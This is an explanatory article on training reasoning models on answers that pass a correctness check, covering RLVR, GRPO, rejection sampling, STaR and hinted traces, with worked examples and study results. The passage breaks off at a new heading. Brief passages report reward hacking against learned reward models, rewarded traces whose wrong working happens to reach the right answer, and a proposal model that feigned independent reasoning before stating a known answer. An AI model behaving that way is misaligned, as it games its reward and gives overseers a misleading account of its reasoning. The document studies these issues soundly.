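# Training reasoning models on answers that pass a correctness check: selection, bias and evidence

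## Reasoning traces, answer checkers and the uses of a correctness label

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers usually start with a model that already predicts text well and train it further on questions with known answers. The model writes many solutions to each question, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training shifts the model towards the solutions that passed. In this setting the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a question. The text it writes before the answer is a reasoning trace, and the program that labels the answer is a checker, which many papers call a "verifier".

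The method is appealing partly because nobody has to read or grade the working. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and tidy formatting, but not the quality of the reasoning. Its average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

For example, a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 50. How many pencils are left? The reference answer is 34. Suppose the policy writes four traces.

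| Trace | Working | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 12 = 84; 84 − 50 = 34 | 34 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 × 12 = 84; 84 + 50 = 134 | 134 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 × 12 = 74; 74 − 50 = 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 × 12 = 74; 74 − 50 = 34 | 34 | 1 |

Trace 4 contains two errors that happen to cancel out. It still gets a 1 because the label depends only on the final answer. A trace with a correct answer but invalid reasoning is a flawed success. Real traces are much longer than these. DeepSeek-AI let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) per trace, and later up to 65,536.

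A question's pass rate, p, is the probability that one sampled trace ends in a correct answer. If two of four sampled traces pass, p may be about one half, but four traces give only a rough estimate.

### How a checker produces the label

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) divides the typical answer checker into extraction, normalisation and comparison, and treats each as a design decision that can go wrong in its own way.

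Extraction finds the final answer in the trace by relying on a convention about where it will be. DeepSeek-AI required the model to put the answer in a specified place, such as a box. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert and colleagues (2024) took the last number in the output when they trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A checker in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* extracts the text between a pair of answer tags. If the tags are missing, the extracted answer is empty and the trace fails, even if the working is good. The comparison uses only the extracted text, so traces 1 and 4 both become "34".

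Normalisation removes differences in notation that should not count. The PyTorch code deletes spaces, commas, dollar signs and some typesetting commands, so "$1,234" and "1234" become identical. It then compares the cleaned answer with the cleaned reference, character by character. If the math-verify library is installed, the code first tries a symbolic comparison, which can recognise two differently written expressions as equal, and matches strings only if that raises an error.

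Small choices in how a checker compares answers matter even for a question as simple as the pencil one. String matching keeps a full stop, so it rejects "34." when the correct answer is "34". It also deletes the comma from a pair of numbers, so it accepts "1,2" when the correct answer is "12". Such choices can have a large combined effect. The four checker configurations in Xin's audit accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of harmless rewrites of a correct answer.

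Unit tests do the same job for programming tasks. The checker runs the submitted program on prepared inputs and returns 1 if the program passes every test. For formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean checks every inference and returns 1 if the proof establishes the formal statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that a proof checker cannot certify that the formal statement captures the intended problem. When no program can check an answer, developers may ask a second language model, called a judge, whether the answer is correct.

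Some checkers use more than two scores. The PyTorch code gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer inside the proper tags and 0 for no answer. Most of the theory assumes scores of only 0 and 1, which makes the mathematics simpler.

### Three uses of the label

The simplest use of a correctness label is to select traces for training. Correctness filtering keeps only the traces whose final answer passes the check. In the example, the developer keeps traces 1 and 4, discards 2 and 3, and fine-tunes the policy on the kept traces. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each successive token in those traces, just as it would if a person had written them. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) calls one version of this method rejection sampling fine-tuning. It notes that an online version, which keeps drawing new traces from the current policy, reinforces every correct response equally and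 does not penalise incorrect ones.

The label can also serve as the reward. Lambert and colleagues named this arrangement reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier reinforcement learning on language models had scored outputs with a learned model of human preferences. Lambert and colleagues replaced that model with a verification function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and kept the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Although the reward depends on the answer, the update applies to the whole trace. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the objective with a 0/1 reward and note that it reinforces any trace that yields a correct answer, which would include Trace 4.

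A third use is to train another model on the labels. An outcome reward model takes a question and a trace and predicts whether the trace is correct. It can score traces on questions that have no reference answer, or supply graded scores where the checker gives only 0 or 1. Shao and colleagues trained a reward model on data labelled by a rule that checked the answers, then used the model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A year later, DeepSeek-AI chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that, in large training runs, they are open to reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to earn a high score that defeat the purpose of the task.

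One project can use a correctness label more than once. DeepSeek-AI ran RLVR, sampled traces from the resulting model, filtered them and fine-tuned on the ones it kept. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the fine-tuning set at about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems.

### From a label to an update

Fine-tuning on selected traces needs no new training method, but RLVR needs a way to convert a reward of 1 into changes to the policy's parameters, the billions of adjustable values that determine its probabilities. Policy gradient methods do this by shifting the parameters so that rewarded traces become more likely.

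Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy produces trace y on question x, and θ for the parameters. The score function of a trace is

s(y) = ∇ log π(y | x),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ, that is, the slope in every parameter at once. The score is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that trace more likely. Because the policy writes one token at a time, the log-probability of a trace is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the score is a sum over tokens too.

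Now let r(y) be the label, 1 or 0. The pass rate is the total probability of all correct traces:

p = Σ r(y) π(y | x).

To raise p, a trainer wants its gradient, ∇p = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x). Nobody can compute that sum, since the possible traces are far too many to list. A line of calculus gets round the problem. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇ log π, and therefore

∇p = Σ π(y | x) r(y) s(y).

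The right-hand side is the average of r(y) s(y) over traces drawn from the policy. A trainer can estimate an average by sampling, so it is enough to draw some traces, label them and average r(y) s(y). REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the resulting update:

θ ← θ + η r(y) s(y),

with η a small step size, the learning rate. A correct trace produces the same kind of step as fine-tuning on that trace would, and a wrong one produces no step. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, remark that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, with the catch that the model being optimised generates its own training outputs. On the pencil question the REINFORCE estimate is (s₁ + s₄)/4. The two failures contribute nothing to the numerator, but they do count in the denominator.

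Most practical methods subtract a baseline b from the reward and use (r(y) − b) s(y). This changes the noise but not the average, as long as b does not depend on the trace it multiplies. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the scores average to zero over the policy's own traces, and so does b times the scores. A common choice, leave-one-out, sets b to the average reward of the other traces in the group. Trace 1 earned 1 and the others earned 0, 0 and 1, so b is one third and the weight on s₁ is two thirds. Trace 2 earned 0 and the others earned 1, 0 and 1, so b is two thirds and the weight on s₂ is minus two thirds. With a baseline, the update therefore pushes the policy away from failed traces.

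### GRPO on the four traces

Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization, GRPO, and DeepSeek-AI used it for R1-Zero with 16 traces per question. It compares each trace with the others sampled for the same question and gives trace i the weight, or advantage,

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives traces 1 and 4 an advantage of +1 and traces 2 and 3 an advantage of −1.

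GRPO gives every token in a trace that trace's advantage. It therefore lowers the probability of the false line "7 × 12 = 74" in trace 3 and raises it in trace 4.

Passing and failing traces get values of equal size only when the group splits evenly. If only trace 1 had passed, the mean reward would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so the passing trace would get +1.73 and each failing trace −0.58. If all four traces had passed, or none had, every reward would equal the mean and the group would contribute no reward signal.

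With k correct traces out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update for one question equals this standard deviation times a contrast, the average score of the correct traces minus the average score of the incorrect ones. For the pencils, the update is 0.5 × [(s₁ + s₄)/2 − (s₂ + s₃)/2]. Their proof leaves out the full method's limit on how far one batch can move the policy and its penalty for drift from a reference model, but neither changes how GRPO computes the advantages.

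### Target quantity, bias and variance

REINFORCE, GRPO and plain filtering turn the same four labels into different updates. Comparing them requires three terms. The target quantity is the number or gradient that an estimate is meant to equal. Bias is the gap between the target and the estimate's average over many repetitions of the sampling. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average, so it measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample.

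Bay and Yearick use a toy policy small enough to work through by hand. It has one parameter, θ, and two possible outputs, right and wrong. The probability of the right output is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the score is 1 − p for the right output and −p for the wrong one. The target is the slope of the pass rate, p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 when p = 0.25. The table gives three ways to estimate this slope.

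| Rule | Estimate when right | Estimate when wrong | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| REINFORCE with baseline 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| Sample until right, then use the score | 0.75 | draw again | 0.75 | 0 |

Both versions of REINFORCE average exactly 0.1875, the slope of p, so they are unbiased. The baseline cuts the variance by more than half without adding bias. The last rule is a simple version of correctness filtering. Its average is 0.5625 too high, and it has no variance here because the toy policy has only one right output (a real policy has a great many). With groups of four, GRPO's average step is about 0.308 by Bay and Yearick's exact formula, which is between the averages for REINFORCE and the last rule.

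If the target is instead the slope of log p, its value is the slope of p divided by p, or 0.1875/0.25 = 0.75. Filtering is then unbiased, and REINFORCE underestimates the slope by 0.5625 on average.

The target could also be the probability that the policy reasons soundly on the pencil question, which is neither a gradient nor a property of final answers. The four labels average 0.5, but only one of the four traces is sound. The average label is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate, but a biased estimate of the rate of sound reasoning because it counts traces like trace 4 as successes. A claim that training on correct answers is biased or unbiased therefore has no definite meaning without a stated target.

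## Selecting correct traces for fine-tuning, and what the selection discards

Correctness filtering turns a pile of labelled traces into a training set. The full procedure has six steps, though many developers stop after the fifth:

1. Sample K traces for each question, at a temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is) high enough for the traces to differ.
2. Run the checker on every final answer.
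3. Drop the traces that fail. A question with no passing trace disappears from the training set.
4. Remove near-identical traces, or cap the number kept for each question.
5. Fine-tune on the remaining traces.
6. Sample new traces from the fine-tuned model and repeat.

The traces may come from the model being trained or from a stronger model, called the teacher. Distillation means training a weaker model, the student, on the teacher's traces. Developers have little reason to repeat the loop in distillation, because the teacher does not change.

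Without a cap on the number of traces kept per question, easy questions dominate the training set. Suppose the developer samples 16 traces per question. A question with a pass rate of 0.9 yields 14.4 passing traces on average, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 yields 0.8, so the easy question gets 18 times the weight. If the developer keeps at most one trace per question, the easy question almost always contributes one, and the hard question does so with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. In the other 44% of cases, all 16 samples fail and the hard question is left out of the training set, whatever the cap.

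### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues applied this loop to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They had about ten worked examples per task and thousands of questions with answers but no working. Prompted with the worked examples, GPT-J wrote one trace per question, and the traces that reached the right answer became its training data. The researchers repeated this until accuracy stopped rising, fine-tuning the original GPT-J in each round to avoid overfitting.

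On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned on answers alone and 68.8% when trained with the loop, although the loop used only 69.7% of the training questions. Scores were much lower on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, at 5.8% with answers alone and 10.1% with the loop, which used a quarter of the questions.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to collect more passing traces, but the resulting models were worse. They attributed this to a large increase in traces that combined correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Random guessing answers a fifth of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. Recent pipelines often sample at 0.6 or 0.7, presumably because stronger models working on questions without answer options are less often right by chance.

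Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the same idea with several traces per question and no repetition. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) is an early study of using it to enlarge a mathematics dataset. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*. They sampled 16 traces per question from a teacher, excluded every question without a correct trace, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the rest. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the model scored 21.2% with only worked examples in its prompt, 29.5% after training on 15,000 examples and 48.5% after training on 100,000. But fine-tuning copies whole traces, including any invalid steps. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) saw such steps accumulate in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, which used a synthetic task where they could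 check every step.

DeepSeek-AI used the same selection on a much larger scale. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so the company added stages before and after the filtering for its successor, R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training started from thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, followed by a first round of reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the filtered traces, and a second round of reinforcement learning. The roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples also included writing and other non-reasoning data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the fine-tuning stage as a way to consolidate the reasoning while restoring general abilities.

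R1 went through reinforcement learning both before and after it was fine-tuned on the filtered data, so we cannot tell from its final scores how much the filtering contributed. The smaller models that DeepSeek-AI distilled from R1 are better evidence of what fine-tuning does on its own. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) lists 800,000 training examples and no reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter version, which scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 and 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

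### Questions on which every sample fails

A training loop that uses only successful traces learns nothing from the questions the model cannot solve, and Zelikman and colleagues found that it eventually stopped solving new ones. To address this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for a rationale, a step they called rationalization. If the new trace ended in the right answer, they removed the hint from the question and trained on the trace as if the model had written it unaided.

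On the pencil question, the model would see the answer 34 and supply the working. It might write "7 × 12 = 84; 84 − 50 = 34" or "7 × 12 = 74; 74 − 50 = 34", and the checker would accept both.

Adding hinted traces raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. In a test on adding long numbers, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. The gain on GSM8K was only 0.6 points, but hinted traces covered just 0.5% of the training questions there.

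*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hinted traces make as good training data as unhinted ones. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, while the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces with correct answers, from the 935 problems that the model had solved under both prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on the traces from each prompt, using the same training recipe.

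| Benchmark | Trained on unhinted traces | Trained on hinted traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad level) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Each score is the average of three training runs. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any fine-tuning, so training on unhinted traces left its score where it was, while training on hinted traces lowered it substantially. The loss ranged from zero on the easiest MATH-500 problems to about 20 points on the hardest. Hinted traces also tended to be shorter, but length does not explain the loss, because the student still scored 95.0% when Lee and colleagues cut each unhinted trace to the length of its hinted counterpart. In a similar experiment on programming problems, the loss was about 9 points. Multiple-choice tests of knowledge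 and science showed no clear loss.

The hint has two parts, the visible answer and the request to reach it. Lee and colleagues separated their effects by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing only the instruction. Telling the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal the answer at the end raised the student's MATH-500 score from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Seeing the answer therefore lowers the score by about a point, and most of the drop comes from the instruction to reason towards it.

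Traces written under that instruction often state the answer early and then justify it. Nearly half stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with about a quarter of the unhinted traces. A student trained only on these early-answer traces scored 64.2%. Deleting the line in which each trace first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of its text, raised the score to 88.8%. On new problems, the students also stated answers early, even though they had not been given them. The student trained on the full hinted set gave no final answer on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for its counterpart trained on unhinted traces.

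Hinted traces may have helped in *STaR* partly because Zelikman and colleagues gave hints only on questions that the model had failed. When Lee and colleagues did the same, accuracy fell by 4.0 points instead of 16.2. Qwen3-8B was also already so good at the test that poor data could do little except harm. A weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rose from 79.6% to 82.4% on hinted traces, although it reached 89.7% on unhinted ones. GPT-J, the model used in *STaR*, had far more room to improve than either, so even inferior traces may have helped it. The size of the penalty is hard to predict from a single case, because it ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across the eight models that Lee and colleagues tried.

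### Hints that leave the derivation to the model

A hint can also help with one step and leave the rest of the problem unsolved. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, built a training set this way with a method called SPLICE. One model writes the traces, and a stronger model acts as a tutor. Only the tutor sees a human-written reference solution.

When the writer finishes a solution, the tutor checks it against the reference. If the solution fails, the program cuts the trace back to the last paragraph that made progress, inserts a hint in the writer's style and lets the writer continue. The first hint names the next goal. If the writer stays stuck, later hints add a claim to establish, then a method, then an outline of the argument, and finally the missing step. Writers tend to ignore hints, so for 200 tokens after each one the program blocks words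 like "Wait" and "Actually" and prevents the writer from ending its reasoning.

Mahdavi and colleagues ran this on 2,500 AIME and olympiad problems. The writer solved 768 unaided, and hints brought the total to 2,130. After removing 121 defective traces, they fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the remaining 2,009. It scored 64.4% on AIME 2024–2026, compared with 60.6% when trained on the writer's 2,500 unedited traces and 59.9% when trained on only the 768 correct ones. The 95% interval for the gain over unedited traces is 1.0 to 6.9 points. On 45 olympiad proofs, graded from 0 to 7, it averaged 1.15, compared with 0.97 when trained on unedited traces. Its advantage over training on the 768 correct traces was 0.11 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

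These gains do not contradict the losses that Lee and colleagues measured. The SPLICE writer gets help where it is stuck, but it has to work out the steps to the result itself, except any that the strongest hint supplies. Nobody gives it the answer and asks for a justification. Too much help still did harm. When Mahdavi and colleagues removed another 219 traces, in which the strongest hints had brought no progress, the student finished 927 of 1,440 proof attempts without being cut off, up from 820. SPLICE also uses a stronger model and human solutions, which STaR did not use, so some of the improvement may come from the extra knowledge in the hints.

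### What disappears with the failures

Most pipelines don't try to recover the questions the generating model fails, so the training set leans towards questions it could already answer. Deng and colleagues found that their teacher model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, almost always solved about 40% of the problems in a large mathematics dataset and almost never solved about 18%. A correctness filter removes nearly all of that 18%, from which a student might have learned the most.

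The filter also changes the kind of reasoning that remains. In *Hint Tuning*, which aims to shorten the traces of reasoning models, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 training traces on difficult problems, of which only 421 had correct answers. The standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens in the full set to about 8,300 in the correct subset, because filtering removed many long, exploratory attempts at the hardest problems.

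The same pattern appears in much shorter traces. Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, found that reasoning on reading-comprehension questions averaged 140 tokens before a correct answer and 244 before a wrong one. The extra length comes partly from harder questions and partly from confusion. A label on the final answer cannot distinguish a promising search that reached the token limit from one that kept repeating itself without progress.

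Deng and colleagues also used some of the wrong attempts. For each question, they joined one or more wrong attempts, a short prompt to reconsider, and a correct trace into a single training example. The questions and correct traces were the same as in their rejection-sampling baseline. With the 100,000-example set, Llama 3 8B improved from 48.5% to 51.4% on MATH and from 14.5% to 20.2% on the harder OlympiadBench. Varied errors helped more than repeated versions of the same error. The method still needs at least one correct trace per question, so it cannot recover questions that the teacher never solved.

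### Filtered and unfiltered data compared

If wrong traces contain useful reasoning, a developer might do better to skip the filter. Fan and colleagues tested this by comparing training on all 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 correct ones. The full set gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, while the correct traces alone gave 43.3% and 33.3%. The researchers concluded that the reasoning process can matter more than the outcome.

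The result is weaker than it looks, partly because the filtered set was less than half the size of the full one. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of correctness from the effect of quantity. Each competition has 30 problems, so the AIME gap is two problems. Before any of this training, the model scored 73.3% on AIME 2025, well above both fine-tuned versions. The HMMT figure also looks unstable, because in the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the full method scores at most 32.7% on that test with any of the four models.

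Other comparisons gave different results. Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reading-comprehension traces and tested it on BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose stereotypes. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports on a weaker teacher training a stronger student, Qwen2.5-14B. The table lists scores from both studies alongside those from Fan and colleagues and from Mahdavi and colleagues, with the number of traces in brackets where known.

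| Source | Test | All traces | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | HMMT 2025 | 53.3% (1,000) | 33.3% (421) | – |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | AIME 2024–2026 | 60.6% (2,500) | 59.9% (768) | – |
| *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* | Average over several benchmarks | 50.0% | 53.5% | 50.3% |
| Kabra and colleagues | BBQ, questions on religion | 72.4% | 87.3% | 13.4% |

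Part of the disagreement comes from dataset size, because filtering shrinks a dataset unless the developer collects more traces to make up for it. Guha and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on the subject, with more than 1,000 controlled comparisons of ways to build a reasoning dataset in mathematics, programming and science. They avoided the size problem by using 31,600 examples in every version of the dataset, and they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. They tried many ways of filtering answers, including checks by a language model and agreement among several samples, and none gave a significant improvement. Taking several answers per question did help, because it let them enlarge a dataset at least 16-fold. The teacher in most of these experiments was DeepSeek-R1, so even the unfiltered traces came from a strong reasoner.

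A wrong answer is also stronger evidence of a bad trace in some tasks than in others. A long mathematical solution can contain dozens of sound steps and one mistake, and a student that copies it learns mostly from the sound steps. The traces that Kabra and colleagues used averaged at most a few hundred tokens, and the task was largely to find the answer in a passage or recognise that the passage did not contain it. Training a student only on failures at that task teaches it to fail, and their student scored far lower after fine-tuning than before.

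Filtering also improved numerical prediction. In *Aligning Reasoning LLMs for Materials Discovery with Physics-Aware Rejection Sampling*, Hyun, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the efficiency of light-emitting devices from their manufacturing recipes. They accepted a trace only if its prediction was within one percentage point of the laboratory measurement and below a physical upper limit. About 20% of the recipes had no acceptable trace and were excluded. The student trained on the accepted traces was more accurate than one trained on all 12 traces for every recipe, despite having far fewer examples. The teacher's unfiltered predictions were off by 2.4 points on average, so the student trained on the larger dataset mostly learned to repeat poor estimates.

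A model that has never written long reasoning can learn its form from both correct and incorrect traces. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), students learned more from a stronger model's traces than from correct solutions written by people, even when all of the model's answers were wrong. The proposed explanation is that another model's text is closer than human writing to what the student would write itself. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that students trained on only wrong answers stayed competitive with students trained on only correct ones, across different teachers and subjects. The two groups also had similar internal representations, as expected if both had learned the same way of reasoning. The benefit of learning this form should shrink once a student already reasons at length, although none of these comparisons tests this directly.

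Nearly all of these experiments score final answers, which could hide a difference in the quality of the reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues graded proofs instead. Fine-tuning on the 768 correct traces gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on all 2,500, with an average score of 1.04 against 0.97. It also produced more proofs that earned at least 6 points out of 7, with 29 in 1,440 attempts against 20. Both sets of high-scoring attempts came from the same five problems, so the advantage may not extend to others.

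## What training on correct traces estimates

If the checker never makes a mistake, Bayes' rule gives the exact distribution of the traces that pass the filter, and a short calculation gives the quantity that training on them increases.

For a question x, the probability of drawing trace y, given that it passed, is the probability of drawing y and passing, divided by the pass rate p:

π₊(y | x) = r(y) π(y | x) / p.

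The traces kept for training are samples from the success-conditioned distribution, which gives wrong traces zero probability and multiplies the probability of every correct trace by 1/p, where p is the policy's probability of producing a correct trace. If the policy wrote one correct solution three times as often as another, the kept set will also contain it three times as often, on average.

The average score of the kept traces follows from the identity behind REINFORCE, ∇p = Σ π(y | x) r(y) s(y). Dividing both sides by p gives

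∇p / p = Σ π₊(y | x) s(y).

The left-hand side is ∇ log p, so the average score of correct traces is the gradient of the log of the pass rate. This is why sampling from the two-output toy policy until the correct output appeared gave exactly the slope of log p.

Among distributions that produce only correct traces, the success-conditioned distribution π₊ is also the closest to the policy. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions. For any distribution q that produces only correct traces, the divergence of q from the policy equals its divergence from π₊ plus log(1/p). The second term does not depend on q, so the total is smallest when q is π₊.

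Fine-tuning and RLVR both move the policy towards this distribution, but they minimise different divergences. Fine-tuning on kept traces minimises one that grows large if the new policy gives very little probability to any kind of correct trace. RLVR with a small penalty for drift minimises the reverse divergence, which is large if the policy produces wrong traces but grows much less if it produces only a few of the correct ones. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that this is why RLVR makes models' outputs more accurate but less varied. They tested objectives between the two on theorem proving in Lean. Objectives near the fine-tuning end gave the best chance of finding at least one proof in 256 attempts, and those near the RLVR end gave the best accuracy on a single attempt.

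### How pooling changes the target

A training set usually mixes traces from thousands of questions, and what it estimates depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose the developer draws N traces per question and pools all those that pass the check. A question with pass rate p supplies Np of these traces on average, and the gradient of their log-probability averages ∇ log p, so the question contributes Np × ∇ log p = N∇p in total. Training on the pooled set therefore follows the gradient of the average pass rate.

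The developer could instead average the scores within each question before averaging across questions, so that every question counts equally. If every question has at least one trace that passes the check, the result estimates the gradient of the average log p. The same filter on the same traces can therefore give an unbiased estimate of either target, depending on how the scores are averaged.

The choice between pooling traces and averaging within questions matters most when questions differ widely in difficulty. If one question has a pass rate of p = 0.02 and another has p = 0.8, pooling gives the easy one 40 times as many traces, while averaging weights the two questions equally. Pooling multiplies the gradient of each question's pass rate by 1, while averaging multiplies it by 1/p, which is 50 for the hard question and 1.25 for the easy one.

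The two targets also give different weight to progress on hard and easy questions. Raising the hard question from 0.02 to 0.04 adds 0.02 to the sum of the pass rates but 0.69 to the sum of their logs. Raising the easy question from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.2 to the first sum and 0.22 to the second. A developer who caps the kept set at one trace per question, perhaps just to stop easy questions from dominating, moves the target from p towards log p.

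### Careful reasoning and guessing

The kept set includes lucky traces as well as good ones. Suppose that, on a certain type of question, the policy reasons carefully with probability 0.2 and guesses with probability 0.8. Careful reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and guessing 10%. The pass rate is

p = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

Careful traces make up 0.18/0.26, or 69%, of the kept set, although they were only 20% of what the policy generated. If the policy learns to choose between the two methods in these proportions, its success rate on new questions of the same type becomes 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 65%. One round of imitation more than doubles the success rate, but the policy still guesses almost a third of the time. The filter raises the share of careful traces only because they reach correct answers more often, and the guesses in the kept set all have correct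 answers.

The figure of 65% assumes that the policy copies the choice of method but the outcome of each attempt is drawn afresh. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) warns that imitating successful actions cannot re-create lucky draws from the environment. When a model writes text, though, there is no outside environment, and the tokens of a guessed answer are the model's own output. Exact imitation of whole traces would therefore reproduce π₊ and score 100% on the training questions, partly by memorising lucky guesses. Only the improved choice of method carries over to new questions, because a memorised guess is useless there.

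### Traces as hidden variables

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical framework that predates the term RLVR. It treats the correct answer as observed data and the trace as a latent, or unobserved, variable. The objective is log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer summed over every trace that could lead to it. Its gradient is the average score under the posterior, the distribution of traces given the correct answer. With a perfect checker, this posterior is π₊.

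Drawing one sample from the posterior takes 1/p attempts on average, or 50 when p = 0.02. TRICE, a method devised by Phan and colleagues, spreads these attempts over training by storing one correct trace for each question. At each visit to a question, the policy generates a new trace, which replaces the stored one if it is correct. Otherwise, the stored trace is used again.

A stored trace comes from an older version of the policy, so it gives a somewhat biased estimate of the gradient of log p. The bias is small if the policy usually succeeds or changes slowly, and largest on hard questions, where stored traces are rarely replaced. TRICE also subtracts a multiple of the new trace's score, which works like the baseline in REINFORCE and pushes the policy away from failed traces.

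*STaR* departs from this estimate in several ways. It chooses the most likely token at each step, so it produces one trace per question instead of sampling from the posterior. It then trains for many steps on the same traces while the policy moves away from the one that generated them. Phan and colleagues also point out that its objective weights each question's log p gradient by p, so questions the model rarely solves contribute little. This weighting is a bias relative to log p, but it is correct for maximizing the average pass rate.

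Phan and colleagues compared the methods on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They trained only a prefix added to its prompt. "Rejection sampling" in the table means drawing several new traces at each training step and averaging the scores of the correct ones.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard (27 varied reasoning tasks) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
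| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE beat STaR by a wide margin on both. By the end of training, it had found a correct trace for 99% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 80% for STaR. But plain rejection sampling did even better on GSM8K, so the results are stronger evidence for drawing new traces than for storing old ones.

Another way to approximate the posterior is to train a second model to propose traces after seeing the answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* and then weight each trace. The weight rises with the probability that the original model would have written the trace without seeing the answer, and with how often the trace leads that model to a correct answer. The first factor is a product over thousands of tokens and can vary enormously, so they replace it with a per-token average, which reduces the variance but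 adds some bias.

The weights matter because a model given the answer as a hint can state it without deriving it. When Phan and colleagues tried a related method, their proposal model learned to reason as if it had not seen the answer and then give the correct answer at the end, whether or not its reasoning supported it.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a "previously unnoticed" bias towards easier questions in rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO, but Phan and colleagues had described the same weighting in STaR two years earlier. Both papers take log p as the target, and the weighting is a bias only relative to that target.

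### What a fixed number of samples estimates

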